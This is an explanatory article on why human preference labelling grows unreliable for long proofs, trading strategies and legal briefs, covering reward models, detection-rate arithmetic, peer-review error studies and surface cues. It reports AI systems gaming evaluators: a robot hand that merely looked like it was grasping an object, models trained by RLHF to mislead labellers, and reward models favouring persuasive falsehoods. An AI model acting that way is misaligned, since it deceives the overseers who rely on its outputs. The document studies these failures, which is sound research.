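# Why preference labelling becomes unreliable for long, specialised outputs such as proofs, trading strategies and legal briefs

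## How a preference label becomes a training signal

In preference labelling, a person reads two outputs that an AI model has produced for the same request and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to train the model to produce outputs more like the ones people chose. The technique built on these labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origin to problems that are hard to specify. For example, people can usually tell which of two answers helps them more, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

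Labellers are less able to tell which of two outputs is better when the outputs are twenty-page proofs, trading strategies or legal briefs. They may not be able to see an error that ruins the document, and then the label records only which output looked better. How much harm this does depends on how the label is used afterwards.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A explains in three plain sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Answer B is longer and warmer, but says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. A labeller (a person who judges model outputs for training or evaluation) knows that B's explanation is wrong and picks A. The record of that choice is a preference label. It includes the prompt, the two answers and which one the labeller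 picked, but not the labeller's reason or how long they spent looking.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this at scale for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect pairs, since an ordering of four outputs contains six comparisons and one of nine contains 36. The training rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

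Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any output. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing the last layer, which normally produces words, and having the network output a single number instead. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs that labellers chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

The chatbot itself first learns from the labels in this stage, where engineers call it the policy. It answers a further set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, none with a human label attached. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. As Lambert explains, the score usually covers the whole response, so even a forty-page document gets a single number, which doesn't show which lines raised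 or lowered the score.

The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy finds outputs that score well but aren't what labellers wanted. Developers can also collect new labels on the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Between rounds, the reward model scores outputs in place of the labellers.

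### From choices to scores

A labeller gives a choice and the policy needs a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out the strengths of competitors from the results of their matches. It assigns every output a score, r, and makes the chance that a labeller prefers A to B depend on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

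Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the prediction depends only on the gap. A high reward score therefore means that labellers would probably pick this output over others like it, not that the output meets any absolute standard.

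To fit the reward model, developers run the formula backwards. They know the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. For each label they take the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller actually made. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the labels:

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

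where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen output and y_r the rejected one. With the scores above, a labeller who picks A adds a loss of 0.31. A labeller who picks B adds 1.31, and training responds by raising B's score and lowering A's. The arithmetic is the same whether that labeller saw something the others missed or simply believed the story about the sea. Nothing in the loss refers to the sky.

Real labels often conflict. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of the labellers. The models predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labellers left out of the training with 69.6%. A reward model therefore predicts a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. But these figures measure agreement rather than how often the judges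 were right, and more than half of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, and depend just as much on the labels.

### The assumption underneath

All of this assumes that the labeller's choice depends on true quality, meaning how good the output is by the standard that matters. The answer about the sky is good if it is correct and a child could follow it, and a proof is good if it is valid.

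*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sets out the assumption formally. In the standard account, a person's desires match some reward function, and their feedback depends on the person, the example in front of them and random noise. If this were accurate, enough labels would average out the noise and leave the person's real wishes. The paper says that reality departs from this account in several ways. The most important here is that the reward model learns from approval, and people can approve of things that are bad. When labellers cannot see the decisive flaw, they choose the output that looks better given their time and knowledge. The reward model is then fitted to their choices as usual, with no warning that they missed the flaw.

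*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) defines three separate scores to test how training changes the gaps between them.

- **True quality.** They call it the oracle reward. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, and so it costs too much for training on any large scale.
- **The labeller's judgement.** This is what developers can afford to collect, usually from one person working against the clock. It carries that person's shortcuts and oversights, including a weakness for answers that are assertive or long.
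- **The reward model's prediction of that judgement.** It is cheap enough to compute for every output during training. It carries over the labeller's weaknesses and can add errors of its own.

The policy is trained only on the predicted preference, so its outputs can score higher on that prediction, and in the labeller's own judgement, without any improvement in their true quality.

For much everyday use, the three scores are probably close together. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Labellers' preference measures quality fairly well for a list of ideas or a short story, where quality is mostly a matter of how the reader reacts, but poorly when quality depends on something the reader has to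 find out.

### Where the method came from, and an early warning

Learning from human ratings and rankings has a long history in machine learning, but the present form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not text, and wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. While they labelled clips, a reward predictor was learning from their answers and the policy was training against the predictor.

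The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the experiments with human labellers took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

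Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the choice is obvious. This accounts for errors that are equally likely in either direction, but not for a mistake that most labellers would make in the same direction.

Such a mistake occurred in the same research, where evaluators judged videos of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Even careful evaluators could be fooled because the video didn't show depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that made distance easy to judge, and warned in the same post that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

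The repair was easy because only one piece of information was missing, somebody had noticed the gap, and a few lines could fill it. Casper and colleagues classify the case as partial observability, meaning that the evaluator cannot see everything that bears on the outcome. They add that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect even when the evaluator has all the information, a point that matters more for documents than for robots. Every line of a proof is on the page, but a labeller with half an hour may still be no better able to judge it than someone judging the robot hand from that camera angle.

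### Which signals train models in 2025 and 2026

Human preference labels were central to training in 2022 but are now one signal among several. Lambert traces the change through successive published recipes. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs, followed by a small run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. By contrast, most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used reasoning problems with checkable answers. Reward models trained on preferences were used at the end to refine its general behaviour.

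Lambert describes roughly this division of labour for the field. Preference tuning handles style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, and brings a smaller gain in capability. Automatic checking handles the domains that permit it. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), those are often mathematics and coding, where a program can, for example, compare an answer with a known solution. Such a check certifies the answer, so it usually can't be applied to an argument written in ordinary prose with no final number to compare.

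For open-ended tasks, developers have increasingly turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written in advance. A language model generally writes a new rubric for each prompt. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a person, often scores each output item by item, and the scores add up to a single reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. One item requires exactly five artefacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and softer items ask for engaging language and a consistent format. The reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge and just as much on the quality of the rubric. *RubricCraft* (2026) points out that once a rubric serves as a reward, its defects become the policy's target.

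Developers also combine the signals. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubric scores for open questions did better than using either alone. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later model from the same Chinese company, notes that rules and test cases can cover tasks that are easy to verify. For hard-to-verify tasks, the developers dropped the conventional reward model and had the model judge outputs itself, guided by rubrics, which required only a small set of human annotations. It is hard to know how far other leading companies have done the same, because the makers of the most complex models no longer publish their full training methods.

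Fewer people now compare two outputs and pick one. But for most prose proofs, trading strategies and legal briefs, no program can judge the whole document, so a person or an LLM has to read it and form an opinion. When an LLM is the judge, developers still need human judgements to train it or to test how well it judges.

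## How errors escape the reader of a long technical document

A labeller comparing two proofs can prefer the valid one for its validity only after noticing the flaw in the other. A flaw the labeller misses is a hidden error, which lowers the output's true quality without affecting the label. Simple arithmetic shows how easily this happens in a long document, and experiments with planted errors indicate roughly how many errors readers catch.

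### What it takes to notice one error

Take an output with a single decisive error, one flaw serious enough to settle which of two outputs is better. The labeller notices it only if the page contains the evidence, they examine the passage in question, and they know enough to recognise what they are looking at. The detection rate, d, is the probability that all of this happens:

d = P(evidence is on the page) × P(reader examines it) × P(reader recognises the error)

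Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Because d is the product of these probabilities, it cannot be higher than the lowest of them. An excellent mathematician who has no time to check a proof may therefore find no more of its errors than a patient reader who knows no mathematics.

Suppose a proof is 40 pages long and takes 15 minutes a page to check carefully. Checking all of it takes 10 hours, so a labeller who has one hour can check four pages, a tenth of the proof. If the error is equally likely to be on any page, the labeller's chance of finding it, d, is at most 0.1, even if they recognise every mistake on the pages they check. If they recognise seven in ten, d is 0.07. A preference label requires comparing two proofs, so an hour for the pair leaves half an hour for each, which halves both values of d.

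Some errors are even harder to catch because the reader must compare two passages to see them. A proof may define a quantity one way on page 3 and use it in another sense on page 31, and each page looks fine by itself. A reader who checks four of the 40 pages at random has a (4/40) × (3/39) chance, or about 0.8%, of checking both. If the proof were twice as long and the reader still had time for only four pages, the chance of checking any given page would halve, but the chance of checking both would fall to about a quarter of what it was.

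A specialist turns first to the step where arguments of that kind usually fail. If half of all decisive errors are in the four pages the specialist would choose, the chance of examining the right passage is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for four of the 40 pages chosen at random. Knowledge therefore affects where people look as well as what they recognise. A labeller without that knowledge who skims all 40 pages at a minute and a half each will see the passage containing the error but probably won't recognise the error.

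### From detection to label accuracy

Now put a sound output beside one with a single decisive error, and suppose that they look equally good otherwise. With probability d the labeller notices the error and picks the sound output. With probability 1 − d they notice nothing and, in effect, flip a coin. The chance of a correct label is therefore

accuracy = d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

| Detection rate d | Correct labels |
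|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% |

The expert who spends an hour on each 40-page proof labels correctly 55% of the time. Reaching 80% would require a detection rate of 0.6, and therefore six hours on each proof.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Labellers sometimes reject sound work for a mistake that isn't there, and a long technical argument has many steps that look wrong to someone who can't follow them. If the labeller wrongly faults the sound output with probability f, and picks at random after faulting both outputs or neither, accuracy becomes (1 + d − f)/2. A labeller who notices 30% of real errors (d = 0.3) and wrongly faults 20% of sound documents (f = 0.2) is right 55% of the time. Being more suspicious improves accuracy only if it raises d by more than it raises f.

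Treating the labeller's choice as a coin flip is also a simplification. If the flawed output looks better, labellers who miss the error will choose it more than half the time, and labelling accuracy can fall below 50%.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers at medical journals planted errors in manuscripts sent to peer reviewers. Much like labellers, peer reviewers have to read a long technical document in limited time and deliver a verdict.

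In 1998 Godlee et al. took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research, 16% of the reviewers found none of the weaknesses. If every reviewer had the same independent 25% chance of spotting each weakness, about 10% would have found none, so some reviewers were probably much worse at spotting them than others.

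*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger trial with about 600 BMJ reviewers. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, gives the average number of major errors found as 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 out of nine, or detection rates of 0.29 to 0.33. At a rate of 0.29, a labeller who compared a pair with one decisive error, and guessed whenever they missed it, would be right about 64% of the time.

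Lack of time is an unlikely explanation. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of between about 109 and 117 minutes on a manuscript, which is long enough to read an ordinary journal article in full. Schroter and colleagues also chose topics that apply across all areas of health care, so that as few reviewers as possible would find the subject unfamiliar. Training helped a little. Reviewers trained through a workshop or a self-taught package found about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, but six months later there was no clear benefit.

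Some reviewers did notice more errors than the counts show. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, unknowingly reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she wrote that her review listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered more detail on request, but nobody asked for it. A labeller can likewise stop reading after finding one fatal flaw and still give the right label.

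Stopping early cannot explain why some reviewers reached the wrong verdict. Rejection was the most appropriate recommendation for all three BMJ papers. Among reviewers who went on to assess a second paper, 70% recommended rejecting the first, compared with 58% of those who dropped out. The reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors. The most commonly detected flaw was biased randomisation, a fault in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection.

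This test was also easier than most preference labelling. If readers had an independent 29% chance of catching each major error, 95% of them would catch at least one of nine, but only 29% would catch a single decisive error.

Test papers are artificial, and reviewers may try less hard, or harder, when they know they are in a study. But in a study of real randomised trials, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Mismatches between distant parts of a document are a particular problem. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another planted-error study, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, although they only had to compare two parts of the manuscript.

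None of these trials varied manuscript length while keeping everything else the same, so the claim that detection falls in proportion to length is inferred from reading time rather than measured.

### How much expertise helps

Extra time does little to help a reader who can't recognise the error. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

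Readers can miss errors even in short, easy text. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had the language model GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in about 50 or 100 words, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Wu and Aji showed pairs of answers to 377 online crowd workers and to 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom they called experts. They converted each group's choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a gap in points corresponds to an expected share of wins.

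Crowd workers rated correct answers 66 Elo points above answers with several major errors, which means a correct answer would win about 59% of direct comparisons. For the experts the gap was 270 points, or about 83%. By the formula above, these figures correspond to detection rates of roughly 0.2 and 0.65. The conversion is crude because Elo ratings also draw on comparisons with ten other kinds of answer, and the experts judged only 200 pairs. The experts were not specialists in the subjects of the questions and spent about two minutes on each pair, so care as well as knowledge may explain why they did better than the crowd workers.

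Specialists and crowd workers attend to different things when they judge answers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired people with degrees and work experience in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between two answers and explain why. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project, WebGPT.

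The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations and the crowd workers in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for specialists and six times for crowd workers, who relied more on whether an answer was concise and gave specific details. The crowd workers usually judged accuracy by looking for support in documents supplied with the answers, which covered only some of the answers' claims. The two groups saw different questions, and the specialists wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Even so, the pattern is consistent with people judging by the qualities they can check.

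Even a reader qualified in the right discipline may miss errors. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2026) studied research reports from AI systems that search the literature and write long answers with citations. They hired five annotators through Upwork, four of them with PhDs. The annotators took 45 to 50 minutes on average to read and rank three reports, or about 15 minutes per report.

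The researchers also compared two depths of expertise. Annotators served as near-experts when they judged reports on existing questions close to their own field, and as deep experts when they judged reports on questions they had written themselves, about topics they knew intimately. An LLM judge scored the same reports, and its ranking matched the near-experts' preference in 65.0% of comparisons and the deep experts' in 57.3%. In a follow-up, annotators reconsidered cases where the judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, with the judge's reasons available. Both groups kept their own answer about 15 to 17% of the time. In the other cases, near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion.

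These comparisons are small, with 60 pairs in one setting and 75 in the other, and nobody independently established who was right. They suggest that a plausible explanation sways near-experts more easily than experts. If a developer hires a computer scientist to label reports from across computer science, that person will be at best a near-expert on most of them.

### When the evidence is not on the page

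A reader with enough time and knowledge can still miss an error if the evidence of it isn't in the document. Peer reviewers, for example, seldom receive the data or code behind a study. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on errors in epidemiology, points out that they therefore cannot check the most important parts of the analysis, and realistically wouldn't have time to do so if they could. The missing evidence may be in the cases a legal brief cites, or, for a trading strategy, in market prices that don't exist yet.

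Omissions are a less obvious kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether 11 AI reviewing systems could find them. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. The best system found 71 of the errors, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's preregistration, the plan that researchers file in advance, along with a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. The remaining text read normally, but a reader could no longer rule out that the authors had picked the results that suited them.

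The tested systems date from the first half of 2026, and Litvak did not count false alarms or have human reviewers check the same papers. But a human reader would face the same difficulty, because no sentence on the page is wrong. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about the missing information, and knowing what belongs in a document can help a reader notice a gap. A specialist hired by Xu and colleagues compared two answers on why people go bald on top of the head, and preferred the one that covered more causes but pointed out that both had left out genetics. A labeller who didn't already know about the genetic cause could have read either answer repeatedly without noticing the omission.

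### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most long documents have no planted errors, so developers have no list of known errors to check labellers against, but they can still measure how often two labellers agree. In Hwang and colleagues' study of research reports, two experts gave the same verdict (a win for either report, or a tie) on 55.0% of pairs. A tie from one expert and a win from the other counted as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues put agreement at 82.9% if such cases count as half an agreement. That figure can't be right as described, since counting all the remaining pairs as half an agreement would give only 77.5%, but ties probably account for much of the disagreement. The study also compared six systems, several of them close in quality, and agreement rose substantially when only three clearly different ones were kept.

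Experts can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports disagreements among mental health specialists that reflect different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot resolve. Agreement also depends on how difficult the text is. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between subject-matter experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that also divided language models. Average agreement across easy and hard documents can therefore look acceptable even when the labels for the hard ones are unreliable.

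High agreement is no proof of accuracy either. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two labellers each find it with probability A, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = A² + (1 − A)²

The agreement rate is the same if A is replaced by 1 − A. The InstructGPT labellers' 73% agreement would fit people who are right 84% of the time or 16% of the time equally well. For everyday requests, 84% is much more plausible, but for a proof whose flaw hardly anyone can see, the agreement figure alone gives no reason to prefer it.

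Adding labellers helps only if they miss different errors. If 101 expert labellers each check four random pages of the 40-page proof, and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This takes 101 hours of reading per proof, while one careful reader could check the whole proof in ten. If all 101 instead read only the first four pages, they all miss an error on page 30, and the majority is right 55% of the time, no better than a single labeller.

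People with the same training may share blind spots. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that homogeneous groups of experts can agree closely while amplifying a shared bias.

Researchers have measured shared errors most precisely in LLM judges, which can label thousands of items cheaply. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The paper's main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. Greater accuracy did not make the errors more independent. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one test, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent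 judges would have.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Across three datasets, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, while the corresponding figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so any mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

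## What decides the label when the errors are not seen

A labeller who finds no fault in either of two documents still has to mark one as better. Labellers usually choose by visible features, such as which proof is longer, tidier or sounds more certain. These features are surface cues, which influence the label but are not the quality the developer wants. Surface cues are often sensible guides to everyday writing, but they can also lead a labeller to prefer the flawed document, and the labels may then be less accurate than random guesses.

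### How labels fall below chance

Take once more a sound output beside one with a single decisive error, which the labeller notices with probability d. Let p be the probability that a labeller who misses the error picks the flawed output. The label is correct if the labeller notices the error, or misses it but picks the sound output anyway:

accuracy = d + (1 − d)(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, this reduces to (1 + d)/2, the accuracy of the coin-flipping labeller. Suppose the labeller notices one error in five (d = 0.2) and the flawed output looks better, so the labeller chooses it 80% of the time when they miss the error (p = 0.8). Accuracy is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, lower than the 0.5 expected from choosing every label by coin toss.

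A wrong label requires both a missed error and a choice of the flawed output, so the formula simplifies to 1 − p(1 − d). This is above one half only if

d > (p − 1/2) / p

| Chance p of picking the flawed output after missing the error | Detection rate d that labels must exceed to beat chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

A labeller who notices more than half of all decisive errors beats chance however misleading the cues are. The BMJ's peer reviewers noticed about 29% of the major errors in one test paper. A labeller with that detection rate would do worse than chance once p passed 0.70. The expert who has an hour for each 40-page proof (d = 0.1) would do worse than chance at a p of 0.56.

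Asking more people makes this worse. If 11 labellers each have an independent 36% chance of being right, the majority is right 17% of the time, and with 101 labellers, about 0.2% of the time. This error is systematic. It leans one way, so it does not average out as random error does, however many labels developers collect.

Research on surface cues mostly measures how much a cue changes votes overall, not how people choose after missing an error, so any value of p for a long technical document is an estimate.

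### Length and formatting

A longer answer to an everyday question often covers more of it, and headings and lists help the reader find things. In a long technical argument, length makes the document look more substantial and reduces the share that the labeller has time to check. Formatting can also mislead the labeller, because a numbered list looks like a chain of reasoning even when the steps don't follow from each other.

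*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer of two answers was also the preferred one. It was preferred in 55.7% of human labels on answers researched on the web, 59.6% of labels based on website users' upvotes for answers to technical questions, and 63.1% of a set of machine-generated labels. This preference for length was modest, but it had a large effect in training. The researchers trained some models with an ordinary reward model and others with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On the web-research questions, the ordinary models beat the models they started from in 58% of comparisons, and the length-trained models did so in 56%. On chat, the figures were 63% for the ordinary models and 64% for the length-trained ones.

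Language models simulating human judges decided those comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the web-research comparisons.

The best-known public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators separated style from the rest of a model's appeal by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

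P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight of that difference in the votes. The difference in length is divided by the two answers' combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) count as nearly equal, and answers of 20 and 40 as very different. Length had a weight of 0.249, and lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.03 or less. By the formula, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer on this measure would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model.

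Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the ranking that also controls for emojis and for how positive or negative the wording is.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the style-controlled ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025. For the paper, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when the two answers were close in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of those wins were surely deserved, because the lowest-rated chatbot often gave answers of a line or two.

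The weights changed with the voters and questions. In the first round, list items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger weights than length (0.17). In the second, the weight for length rose to 0.39 and bold text had no effect. Together, the four weights give a rough estimate of p: an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win about 66% of first-round votes against an equally strong rival, and 67% in the second round. If labellers who miss the decisive error in a proof behave like these voters, and the flawed proof leads by the same margin on these features, labellers need to notice about a quarter of such errors to do better than chance. Labellers working on proofs may well behave differently from conference visitors judging chat answers.

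### Confident tone and fluency

In specialised writing, people who know the subject can sound less sure than people who don't, though in conversation the opposite is often true. A careful mathematician states the conditions under which a lemma holds and points out the step that still worries them, while someone whose proof is wrong may assert the same step flatly.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the outputs, and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample carefully. The table leaves out outputs in which the model refused to answer.

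| Hidden instruction | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which contained the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the errors in the cautious outputs and 9% in the assertive ones. A confident tone settles the choice when a labeller misses the error, and it also seems to make the labeller less likely to notice the error, which lowers d while raising p.

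The sample was small, with at most about 60 outputs for each instruction, and the researchers were checking their own hypothesis. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

Crowdworkers also gave higher overall scores to outputs that other crowdworkers had rated as more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive. In a separate test, they compared overall scores with the errors a different group marked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it far less.

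Fluency also misleads labellers. People who take care over their sentences often take care over the substance too, so clumsy prose in human writing is a useful warning that the content may be poor. Any reader of the language can also check grammar. Wu and Aji found that their judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

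But two outputs from current models seldom differ much in fluency. As early as 2023, crowdworkers found language errors in only about 1% of the outputs that Hosking and colleagues collected. Fluency therefore rarely decides between two machine-written proofs. However, labellers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to warn them of a mistake, because the model writes just as smoothly when the argument is wrong.

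A reader's general impression of an output may also affect how they rate qualities they haven't checked. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. A good impression can probably raise ratings in the same way.

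### Apparent thoroughness and citations

Covering more is part of what makes a holiday itinerary or a list of ideas good. But a proof that needs ten cases fails if one is missing, however carefully the other nine are worked. Those nine still make a strong impression on a labeller who doesn't know that there should be ten.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an explanation can affect a reward model's scores. The experiment used prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for comment. One reply corrected the user without giving reasons, another corrected the user and explained why, and a third argued persuasively that the user was right. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It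 usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher in 45% of cases.

Five crowdworkers without internet access compared the explained correction with the persuasive falsehood in each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The false replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Training a policy involves a similar kind of selection.

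Citations are a more specific sign of thoroughness, because they suggest that the writer has looked something up. But a citation is evidence only for a reader who opens the source and can tell whether it supports the claim.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the general public on chatbots that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations went with a better chance of winning the vote, with a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones did so almost as strongly, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with the vote. The study is correlational, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the voters.

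Researchers judging scientific answers were less swayed by citation count and length. *SciArena* (2025) reports votes by 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training in the task. The number of citations had little effect on their votes (0.039). Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it by about as much (−0.154). Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total, and length had no significant effect on their choices.

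These voters knew the field and could open the sources, and the platform had stripped out most of the formatting. They could therefore check a citation rather than just take it as a sign of quality. A labeller with 40 pages and 200 references can also open the sources, but does not have time to check them.

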